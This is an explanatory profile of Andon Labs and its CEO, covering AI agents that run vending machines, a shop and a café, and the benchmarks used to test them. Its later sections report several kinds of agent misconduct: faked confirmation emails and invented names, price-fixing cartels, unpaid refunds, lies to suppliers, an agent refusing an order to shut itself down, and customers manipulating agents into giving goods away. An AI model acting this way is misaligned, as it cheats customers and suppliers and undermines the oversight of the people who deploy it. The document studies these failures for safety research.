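# Lukas Petersson on AI-Run Organizations and Testing AI Agents in the Real World

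## Who Lukas Petersson is and what Andon Labs is trying to do

Lukas Petersson is chief executive and co-founder of Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well AI systems can run businesses. The company puts an AI system in charge of a vending machine, shop or café, gives it money and a way to contact suppliers, and records what happens. Petersson expects such systems to run whole organizations before long. He thinks safety researchers should observe them working with real customers over months, not only in simulations.

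Petersson studied engineering mathematics and engineering physics at Lund University in Sweden, and spent an exchange year at ETH Zurich studying machine learning and robotics. According to AI Engineer's *Lukas Petersson*, a conference speaker profile, his earlier jobs included work on flight software at the European Space Agency, autonomy at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, research at Google on models that handle more than one kind of data, and research at Disney on robots that learn to interact with people. He also writes a Substack newsletter about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

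In 2023 he and Emil Fröberg founded Vectorview, which later became Andon Labs. It went through the Winter 2024 batch of Y Combinator, a Californian accelerator that funds and coaches young companies in groups. Axel Backlund joined later as a co-founder and is now chief technology officer. Fröberg stepped down as chief executive but kept his shares, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* lists a team of ten.

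Vectorview sold evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do and how it misbehaves. Andon Labs still sells them, mainly to AI laboratories, but has added businesses of its own. In late 2024 the team began work on Vending-Bench, a simulation that scores a model on the money it makes from a vending machine. The company later explained this choice in a blog post. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* ("Why Andon Labs released Pion") (technews, 2026) summarises the post in Japanese. Vending-Bench grew out of a set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as disabling safety devices or running mass phishing campaigns. The team was most concerned about the ability to earn money, because a system with bad aims could use its profits to pursue them. The team then decided that simulation was not enough and asked Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models, for space in its office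 for a real machine.

### The vocabulary, with a vending machine

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) that is given tools and left to take a series of actions towards a goal. For an agent running a vending machine, the goal is to make a profit, and the tools are an email account, a means of payment and web access. The agent writes to a wholesaler, pays the invoice, sets the price of a can of cola and asks someone to refill the shelves.

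The business counts as an autonomous organization because the agent makes the operating decisions, even though someone still has to carry the cans. The work is also long-horizon, meaning it runs for weeks or months, or for thousands of actions, so a price set too low on the third day can empty the account by the thirtieth. Long-term coherence is an agent's ability to keep pursuing its goal sensibly over that time. A test is a real-world deployment when the money, customers, suppliers or staff are real rather than simulated.

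An agent has a human in the loop if, for example, a person must approve each order before the payment goes out. Human oversight is broader and covers anything people do to watch, correct, approve or stop the agent, including reading its emails at the end of the week or shutting it down. AI control is research on limiting the harm an AI system can do even if its aims are bad. For an agent running a vending machine, that could mean a spending cap or a second model that reads outgoing emails and blocks suspicious ones. Andon Labs says it is building the "Safe Autonomous Organization", by which it means an organization whose safety does not depend on people approving each decision.

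### The bitter lesson, applied to companies

Much of this strategy follows from *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson*, an essay Petersson published in January 2025. The title refers to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The reason is the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a system mainly by building in what people already know about the problem. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others.

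Petersson applied the observation about research to products. He writes that models that rely on domain knowledge "consistently get overtaken by those that leverage compute". *The Bitter Lesson Scale Beats Cleverness*, an unsigned note on the same theme, reproduces that passage under his name. He finds "striking parallels" in today's AI products. The fullest retelling is *Why Vertical AI Startups Are Facing an Inevitable Downfall*, in which a pseudonymous blogger, Architect, condenses what appears to be Petersson's whole four-chapter series without naming him.

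In that retelling, the argument starts with two ways of classifying AI products. A product is vertical if it serves one narrow trade and general if it can take on many tasks. It is a workflow if programmers have fixed the order of the steps, and an agent if the model chooses the order. For example, a workflow that prepares slide decks for one industry queries a database, has a small model summarise the results and a larger one refine them, checks the text and produces the slides, always in that order. A vertical agent for the same job has the same tools but decides when to use each. A general agent operates an ordinary computer, as a remote colleague would, instead of relying on special software.

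Today the fixed pipeline may well be the most reliable of these. The argument is that its advantage cannot last, and the reason is a trade-off from statistics. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that comes from a method's built-in assumptions, and variance is the error that comes from its instability. A fixed workflow has low variance because it does the same thing each time, but high bias because its designers' assumptions about the job are built in. A general agent has high variance and low bias. More data and computation reduce variance but don't remove built-in assumptions, so the general agent has more room to improve. The analogy is loose, since work such as a slide deck has no squared error, but it implies that the improvement should come from lower variance.

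If a general agent can do the job, a customer can switch to it with little effort or expense, much as they would take on a remote colleague. Of the seven kinds of lasting competitive advantage listed by the business strategist Hamilton Helmer, Architect finds only one that a vertical product can plausibly hold, which is an exclusive resource such as data or a patent. General agents should become reliable enough to replace many workflow products between 2025 and 2027. Five things could delay them: scaling could stall, regulators could step in after a major accident, users could refuse to trust agents that make things up, labs could withhold their best models, or the models could remain too expensive to run.

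That leaves founders with four options. They can build a vertical product if they control an exclusive resource. They can sell access to somebody else's general agent, with uncertain profits. They can work with open-source models, which trail the leading laboratories' models on complex agent tasks. Or they can become suppliers to the laboratories, as Andon Labs has done, with laboratories as its main customers.

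### What a model cannot know

The essay drew 129 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The best objection came early, from a commenter called CharlieDigital, who wrote that no model, however good, can answer questions about information it was never given. For example, the details of a drug in a company's pipeline sit in several internal systems, and getting them out is more a "people problem" than a technical one. On this view, the lasting work in AI products is supplying context, the private information a model needs.

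Several people replied that agents will soon fetch the context themselves by searching a firm's files, calling its software and navigating its desktops. CharlieDigital answered that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to build the index that the agent searches. Another commenter added that much of what guides decisions in a firm was never written down.

A shorter reply, that the model is no different from any person who lacks the same information, weakens the objection more. A new employee also starts out ignorant, and learns by asking around. A chatbot that answers one question at a time can't do that, but an agent with an email account and months in the job can at least try, so the objection is weaker against the sort of system Petersson has in mind than against the products of early 2025. Getting permission is still a problem. One commenter guessed that a bot to collect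 a firm's context takes about two weeks to build, while persuading a drug company to let it read the email is "dauntingly difficult". Better models do not obviously help with that. The need for permission doesn't help the start-ups either, since, as others in the thread pointed out, a firm will sooner give its data to a supplier it already trusts.

Petersson has since conceded that undocumented, physical work is harder for agents. At a conference that Fortune (2026) reported on, he told an executive in the audience that agents do better in simpler operations. He said the vending machine suits them best, while the shop and the café are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators, and "there's no API for a coffee maker" (an API lets one program give commands to another).

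Another complaint in the thread was that the lesson does not carry over, because Sutton wrote about inventing AI methods and Petersson about applying them. This seems only half right. As computation gets cheaper, the model inside a product improves, and software written to patch that model's weaknesses becomes redundant. The lesson does not apply to software that exists for another reason, such as connecting to a firm's records.

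Timing is the harder problem for a founder. One sceptic asked whether somebody with a good idea for a spam filter twenty-five years ago should have dropped it because language models would one day do the job. The same question applies to Sutton's own history. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objects that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on both massive search and expert knowledge of chess to win. He grants that AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, supports Sutton's view. But AlphaZero came twenty years after Deep Blue, and a start-up can make its founders rich and close in less time than that. The essay's advice therefore depends much more on its dates than on its history, which can't be used to work them out.

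### From the essay to the company

In a recruitment notice, Y Combinator's *Jobs at Andon Labs*, the company writes that Silicon Valley is rushing to build software around today's AI, but that by 2027 models will be useful without it. The only software anyone will need, it says, is "the safety protocols to align and control them". (To align a model is to give it the aims its makers intend.) The statement is the company's, not Petersson's own, but it is recognisably the argument of his essay, with an exception added for safety protocols.

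The exception for safety software needs defending, because a spending cap or an email filter is also hand-built software around a model, and by the essay's logic better models should make it obsolete too. The answer from AI control is that skill doesn't guarantee good aims. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more harm if its aims are bad. A Hacker News commenter reached the same conclusion from ordinary office practice, saying that a "drop in remote worker" will still need its work checked and its access secured in case it turns out to be a bad actor. But anyone who expects better models to also behave better has no particular reason to exempt safety software from the bitter lesson.

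Andon Labs plans to launch autonomous organizations one after another, expand them, and test AI control methods inside them. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the purpose is to expose safety problems "before they can cause widespread harm". The company's Y Combinator profile dismisses safety from humans in the loop as "a mirage".

In September 2026 the company opened the platform behind its own businesses to outsiders, under the name Pion. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Andon Labs describes an agent that can run any company, with access to email, phone, banking and a browser. For now Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. The company says it wants many more experiments, in many more trades, than a small team could run itself. It admits that large numbers of unattended businesses would mean more accidents, and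 argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. Pion fits the essay's preference for general agents, but it fits the 2027 statement less well because it mostly provides tools, not safety protocols.

Petersson therefore benefits commercially if people believe that agents will soon run companies, because that gives them a reason to want Pion. He also benefits if they believe such companies will be dangerous without new safety methods, since they then have a reason to pay for evaluations and for whatever safety software Andon Labs develops. The company's testing customers are also largely the makers of the models it tests, and it advertises its "front row seat" with them to recruits.

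Andon Labs' commercial interest doesn't make its claims wrong, and the company does publish unflattering results. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which models think up their own businesses and compete for actual profit, the scoreboard lists fifteen ventures with twelve sales between them. All fifteen are losing money, from $18 to $503 each. The company says the shop and the café were also in the red in September 2026. But bad results do an evaluation company fairly little harm, because a laboratory pays for a test partly to find faults. Andon Labs would be hurt if agents stayed useless for years or became so dependable that nobody bothered to test them. Its published judgements therefore deserve the most scrutiny where they rule out those two outcomes.

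Besides its AI-operated radio stations, the company's main deployments and trials have been these:

- Mid-2025: with Anthropic, a month-long trial of an agent running a vending business in Anthropic's office.
- December 2025: a vending machine for the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters talk the agent into giving away the stock.
- April 2026: Andon Market, a San Francisco shop on a three-year lease, under an agent named Luna.
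- April 2026: a Stockholm café under an agent named Mona, the subject of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).
- By June 2026: Vendo, an agent that buys supplies for a *Fortune* conference, in a trial with about 25 of the magazine's journalists.
- September 2026: Pion, the platform for other people's businesses, opens its waiting list.

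## The claim that AI agents will soon run businesses

In June 2026 Petersson told an audience of chief operating officers that he thought AI was zero years away from running a vending-machine company, maybe two from running "a Walmart or something" and maybe five from running health care. He also expected AI to be smarter than people within two or three years. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Fortune's report on the session, attributes the differences between the industries to regulation and physical unpredictability, not intelligence.

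Petersson's main reason was how quickly his company had progressed in the previous year, from one vending machine to a Stockholm café with human staff. The café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. He expected new firms that "basically have no humans in them at all" to undercut established companies. He thought top executives would probably keep their jobs but have few colleagues.

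The dates are hard to check because Petersson didn't say exactly what will have happened by then. "A Walmart" could be one store or the whole corporation. An agent might handle the daily work of a business and still lose money, and a profitable AI-run firm might be no threat to its competitors. There is much more evidence about how well agents do the daily work than about whether they make a profit, and very little about whether they displace other firms.

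### Vending-Bench

The longest series of measurements comes from Andon Labs' own simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers, check its stock and bank balance, and keep notes. A second agent stood in for a human helper, filling the machine, collecting the cash and setting prices on request. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real suppliers.

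The program used a formula to calculate what customers bought. Each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The program then adjusted for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and added random noise.

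A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, which was cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the agent's job for five hours through a chat window.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
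|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Only two of the nine models beat the person on average. One of them, o3-mini, led narrowly and took longer to do it, selling for an average of 86 simulated days, while the person's whole run covered 67. The other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, led by much more, but only three of its five runs made money, and in at least one it sold nothing. There was only one human run, so we can't tell how much people's results vary. The participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, which is plausible but is only their own estimate.

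The runs usually collapsed over a small mistake about deliveries. The agent asked its helper to fill the machine on the morning of the arrival date given in a supplier's email, although the goods might not come until later that day. When the restocking failed, the agent treated it as an emergency. In the shortest Sonnet run, it declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action over goods that had in fact arrived. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing its commands as ordinary sentences, which had no effect. The agents could have recovered from all of this by waiting a few hours and checking the stock again.

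Growing input can't fully explain why the models stopped making sales. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, held the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and older messages dropped out. The input therefore stopped growing once the window was full, but Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average. Backlund and Petersson also found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day each model's window filled up and the day its sales stopped.

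That comparison is weaker evidence against forgetting, because seven of the nine models stopped selling only after their context windows were full and old messages had begun to disappear. A separate trial with GPT-4o mini is stronger evidence, because agents with larger windows did worse than agents with smaller ones. The trial covered one weak model with five runs per setting, but its result fits the record of the failed runs, where the trouble began when agents misread a delivery date, not when they forgot it.

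### Rising scores, with reversals

The current version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It runs for a simulated year and scores models only on the money in the bank at the end. It adds suppliers who cheat or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. On the September 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first with an average of $15,515. A line fitted to the record-setting models' scores rises by $822 a month.

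This is good evidence for Petersson's claim of rapid progress, but models still have much room to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times the record. At $822 a month, models would need almost five more years to get there. That fits poorly with "zero years", although the $63,000 is a calculation, not an achieved score, and progress may not follow a straight line.

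Newer models have also repeatedly done worse than older ones. In his conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), Petersson said that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had both scored below Opus 4.7, and that the team at first suspected a fault in its benchmark. He said Opus 4.8 did worse because Anthropic had removed a part of its training that was meant to develop business skills. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) later reported that Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428.

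In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also suspected throughout that it was being tested. It recalled from the 2025 paper that every product had an elasticity and a reference price, and it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. Its suspicion, as well as its poor business sense, may therefore have lowered its score.

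By Petersson's account of Opus 4.8, business skill depends partly on whether a laboratory trains for it. These reversals would be surprising if the skill simply came with general ability, as the "bitter lesson" essay suggests. Laboratories could choose to train for it, and could do so quickly, but the dates he predicts would then depend on their priorities as well as on how capable the models become.

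### Machines with real customers

The evidence for "zero years" comes mostly from physical vending machines. Petersson told Fortune that six months after the start of Project Vend, the trial in Anthropic's office, the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he didn't think people could do much better. In his conference talk, he likewise described machines that struggled at first, became workable after about six months and eventually seemed too easy.

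Petersson is judging his own company's work, and the sales figures support a weaker conclusion than his. By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies and taken in more than $14,000 in sales. The agents could pay Andon Labs a fee for help with ordering and restocking. The $14,000 is revenue, so it doesn't show whether the machines made a profit. Unlike most new businesses, the machines also had customers in the building from the first day.

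A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom was a harder test. According to the news site Futurism, one agent ran a large vending kiosk and a second acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ended in financial ruin. Adding an AI manager evidently didn't protect the business from customers who were trying to talk it out of its money.

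Six months later, Fortune staff were less successful when they tried to manipulate Vendo, the agent buying supplies for their conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as official, but Vendo refused that too. It also refused when a staff member told it to terminate itself and hand control back to a person. That could be sensible, since an agent serving 25 people shouldn't shut down whenever one of them asks, but it would be alarming if the staff member had the authority to give the order. Lichtenberg writes that this refusal gave Petersson "visible pause".

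Vendo did much worse at the ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought that it hadn't bought. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent is very good with a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at the same time.

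An agent can do the daily work of a very simple business, and models have become harder to trick, although a newsroom kiosk and a conference order are too different for a strict comparison. The two-year prediction for Walmart looks less secure. A supermarket has far more than a hundred things going on at once, and its managers need to trust the stock records, so Vendo's false entries weaken the prediction more than its refusals support it.

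### Making a profit without help

A vending machine's manager mostly has to avoid mistakes. Most businesses also have to find customers and decide what to offer them, and agents have done poorly at this.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested this claim with a simulated software company. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and tries to have as much cash as possible after 500 days. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with corporate clients, using 34 tools and a business database. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations and social media, while competitors keep raising expectations. The researchers used fixed rules for almost every outcome, partly because a supplier played by a language model, as in Vending-Bench, can reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

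Sixteen models had three runs each. Only three finished above $1 million in their best run: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Each of those three also went bankrupt at least once. A short program that used no AI made $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted computing capacity to recent use.

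The contest wasn't quite fair to the models, because the researchers tried many settings of the program in the simulator and reported the best, whereas each model had to learn the market as it went. Even so, a simple, steady policy was available, and no model found one as good. High scores did not always mean a healthy company, because a model could do well on the test by finishing with a lot of cash and no customers. Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Only Fable 5 kept a customer base into the final week.

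Trials with real money have gone worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent received $350 and a working phone app with 61 users, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours it had made some legitimate improvements to the software and gained five users, but it had brought in no new revenue and its balance had fallen to $250.50. The agent had spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

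Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). In 72 hours they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the experimenters voided them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them, and Muse slept for over 40 hours. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what they spent on transactions.

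Andon Labs set stricter rules for *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the test that produced the fifteen loss-making ventures. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business. The rules forbade human help and cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell them something). The businesses had to deliver products within 24 hours and couldn't sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

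Based on Andon Labs' scoreboard, GPT lost an average of $89 per business, Claude $203 and Gemini $256, so all three did worse than an agent that left its $1,000 unspent would have done. GPT had the smallest average loss and spent the least, but it made none of the twelve sales, while Claude made eleven.

The losses are weak evidence, because three days is far too short to judge a new company and few human founders would be in profit by then either. The lack of sales is stronger evidence, particularly alongside the Bottleneck trials, where agents were free to contact strangers and mostly annoyed them. In both settings, the agents quickly set up a business but couldn't find people who wanted to buy from it. These results don't rule out a profitable AI-run firm in two years, but agents would need to get better at finding customers, a skill that running an office vending machine hardly tests.

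### Displacing existing firms

Petersson argues that a firm without people has lower costs, so it can charge less and take customers from firms that still pay staff. But Luna, the agent in charge of his San Francisco shop, hired two full-time workers because somebody has to be in the store. An AI-run supermarket would save on managers before it saved on shelf-stackers and cashiers. Running the models also costs money, as the Bottleneck trials show, although that cost could fall.

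A greater difficulty is that established companies can buy the same agents. Walmart, for example, already has stores, suppliers and bulk discounts. New firms would gain a lasting advantage only if the old ones were slow to change.

Existing companies may well be slow to change. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace will depend more on organizational change than on capability. This counts against Petersson's dates, since a model able to run a Walmart could be available for years before Walmart let it. It is a weaker objection to his claim about newcomers, which have no old organization to rebuild. But newcomers still need permits, premises, credit and customers' trust, which a better model doesn't supply. The café's successful inspection shows that regulators needn't be an obstacle for one small business in one country, but it is little evidence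 about hospitals, where Petersson himself expects the longest wait. No AI-run firm in any of these trials took a noticeable share of a market from a competitor, so the forecast that such firms will do so still rests on argument.

For companies that want to find out for themselves, Petersson recommends building a "shadow copy" of the company that an AI runs alongside the real one, to see where the AI fails and how far it is from replacing everyone. For some work, this is cheap and informative. For example, a company can compare the AI's sales forecast with actual sales, or its handling of an invoice with an accountant's.

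It works less well for decisions that change how other people behave. If the shadow copy would have charged 10% less, the company can't tell from its records how many more customers would have come, because customers only saw the real price. Andon Labs had a similar problem at its café, which had never opened outside its usual hours. Petersson says that when the team asked the GPT agent to justify those hours, it replied that they were the best possible, since there had been no sales outside them.

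## The case for testing agents in real deployments over long periods

Petersson wants AI laboratories to test a new model in a few closely watched real businesses before releasing it to everyone. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he said that a closed simulation such as Vending-Bench gives "not enough information", while releasing a dangerous model to the whole world at once could be disastrous. Andon Labs' machines and shops would be the stage in between. He and Backlund discussed the subject again in Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview published in June 2026, which they recorded as the Stockholm café was opening.

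Part of their case is that some faults take time to appear. Backlund said the agent in Anthropic's office usually resisted a trick that came in one or two messages, but always came to believe a story built up over ten or more. Petersson recalled that the same agent once spent more than 36 hours convinced it was human, and promised to meet customers in a blue shirt and red tie. A ten-minute test would have missed both faults. These cases support long tests, but not necessarily real deployments. A long simulation can also reveal faults, as Vending-Bench did when one of its agents wrote to the FBI.

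The separate argument for using real customers is that they reveal what designers left out of a simulation. Backlund said the team had expected the office agent to study its sales and adjust its stock. Instead, employees used the chat channel to order strange specialty items, and Andon Labs learned most from those requests. Its first simulation had no customers who could talk. However, designers can simulate such behavior once they know about it, and Andon Labs has since added simulated customers who demand refunds.

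Petersson doubts that his early deployments were realistic. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a machine in an AI laboratory was probably less realistic than the simulation, because the researchers there treat it as a mascot and play tricks on it. Backlund disagreed, saying that people will mess with any agent they can chat to.

Their best reason for testing outside simulations is that a model may notice it is in one. Petersson compares this to the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. Nobody worries when a player kills someone in the game, because people can tell a game from real life. He isn't sure that models can, and "wouldn't wanna bet on that". Backlund added that models are extremely good at detecting simulations but may carry their habits from simulations into the real world, which he said is "exactly why" the company runs real tests too. When the team told an agent in one experiment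 that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody, it behaved even worse.

That experiment is good evidence that a model's beliefs about its situation affect how it behaves. Petersson and Backlund still have to assume that an agent in a real deployment will believe the deployment is real. An agent that sells tungsten cubes to AI researchers, several of whom try to trick it every day, has some reason to suspect that it is being tested.

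Petersson mostly assumes, rather than argues, that small failures now warn of large ones later. He wants to collect examples of agents treating people badly while few people work for agents, so that builders can prevent the same faults when many do. This works only if future failures resemble present ones, and many won't. In Butter-Bench, Andon Labs' test of language models steering a household robot, an old Claude model with a broken charger and a draining battery wrote a musical about its predicament. Newer models did nothing so extreme. Petersson responds that we should ignore faults that fade from one model to the next and worry about those that grow. That is sensible, but it requires testing many models under the same conditions, which is much easier in a simulation than in a real deployment. It also can't detect faults that have no early version. A model that would misuse real power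 might run a vending machine well because the job gives it so little power to misuse.

Petersson also wants to persuade the public. He told Latent Space that a pause in AI development sounds ridiculous to people who think AI is only chatbots, but less so once they have seen what agents can do. A shop that people can visit is probably more persuasive than a leaderboard, whether or not it is a better experiment.

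### Findings from seven vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) has the fullest published results from the early deployments. It covers the company's first seven machines, which ran on six language models and had more than 500 users. Shortly before it came out, Petersson said on the podcast that the monitoring had found "nothing concerning". Backlund immediately qualified this by describing an agent that told a customer an order was on its way when it hadn't contacted the supplier. When asked for proof, the agent wrote itself a fake confirmation email and forwarded it to the team.

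The main problem described in the report is that every agent was far too eager to please. Agents gave discounts against explicit instructions and quoted prices that were too low. One created a board of directors for itself and made a trusted customer its chairman.

The most expensive example involved an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet, which had declared a "Happy Hour" and was selling everything for $1. A customer the report calls Mark asked whether he could buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, Ben, asked for a thousand of these. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben told it to do the maths properly, and it agreed to the following:

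1,000 × $50 = $50,000 of credit, for 1,000 × $1 = $1,000

At face value, the business had just promised to give away $49,000, about three and a half times the roughly $14,000 in total sales from all seven machines. The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, so he paid nothing. After $13 for his other orders, he had $48,987 left to spend. In a later alert to Andon Labs, the agent still listed his $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

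The agent estimated that the goods it had promised, including a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, would have cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. The business never lost that much, because somebody asked the agent whether Happy Hour was financially viable, and it eventually cancelled the orders. A customer had also persuaded the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and it seemed to prioritize raising those scores over making money.

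Other agents invented facts. One running on GPT-5 falsely told Backlund that it had a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart, and when he challenged it, it gave him the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Another, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, told Petersson that a pricing team set its prices. When he asked for names, it wrote in its reasoning that it should not make up real ones, but still gave him four invented names.

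Andon Labs says it is hard to tell deception from forgetfulness or hallucination (when a model confidently states false information). That seems right for most wrong answers about an order, but less so for the four names, because the model had just written down the reason not to give them.

Agents also worked each other up in a deployment where a chief executive agent supervised two others, and their messages became steadily more grandiose. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the chief executive called the idea an "empire transformation". Another time, Andon Labs' staff were slow to answer while customers waited for refunds. After about half an hour, the same agent was writing page after page about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filing meaningless tasks. Andon Labs warns that agents in this state stop using their tools efficiently.

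The signs of power-seeking were mild. The agents tried to reach new markets and more customers, as any business would. The company did not see any of them collect sensitive information or resist being shut down. Over several months, neither of the two junior agents tried to overrule their chief executive. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

These findings depended on a real deployment to very different degrees. Happy Hour is the strongest case for one, because a test designer is unlikely to have thought of a customer paying for store credit with the same store credit. The invented tool and the invented team could have been found without a vending machine, since Backlund and Petersson drew them out by asking pointed questions, which anyone can do in a chat window. The apocalyptic messages took time and several agents to emerge, but a long simulation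 could provide both.

### Price-fixing in a simulation

Andon Labs' most worrying result came from a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, on which it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Radio Royal reported that the model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. Petersson said the team routinely asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search each new model's records for anything worth tweeting about. It had found little before, but this time it found about ten lies and, by his rough count, a hundred instances of price-fixing.

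A simulated customer asked for a $3.50 refund on a faulty product. Opus 4.6 promised to pay but never did, reasoning that "every dollar matters". The company also told Inc. that the model had lied to suppliers about buying only from them. In Arena mode, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%.

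One could argue that the model was only following its instructions, and that it may have taken the test for a game. Petersson's team tested the effect of the instructions by changing them. A model told that its score depended only on ethics did none of these things, and intermediate wordings produced intermediate amounts of misconduct. Petersson doesn't think the instructions excuse the model, because many real businesses will write aggressive ones. He also said that OpenAI's and Google's models almost never behaved this way in the same test, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. He allowed that those models might just hide it better.

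All this weakens his claim that a closed test gives too little information. The simulation let the team run each model about ten times, compare models from several makers and vary the instructions, which they could not have done quickly in a real shop. No real customer went without a refund. Price-fixing is also illegal, so Andon Labs could hardly let an agent do it to the public. The simulation can't establish whether Opus 4.6 would have cheated a person it believed to be real. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the same caution about a later model, which fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

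The results for other Claude models make it hard to predict later behavior from early failures. Petersson told Latent Space that every Claude model since Opus 4.6 had continued in the wrong direction. Then Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and had dropped the other misconduct. But according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model lied to a supplier about a rival's quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Petersson was right to take the first signs seriously, but a prediction based on Opus 4.8 would have been wrong about its successor.

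### The café in Stockholm

The café was a much more ambitious deployment than a vending machine. Andon Labs gave its agent Mona a lease and some starting capital, and told it to run the café at a profit. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes how Mona applied for permits, planned the menu, found suppliers and advertised for staff on Indeed and LinkedIn. It interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people, one of whom had thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April.

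*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length the company's own account of Mona's mistakes. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

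Mona also dealt with people outside the café. It applied to the police for permission to put seats outdoors and enclosed a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit. When it ordered the wrong thing, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order.

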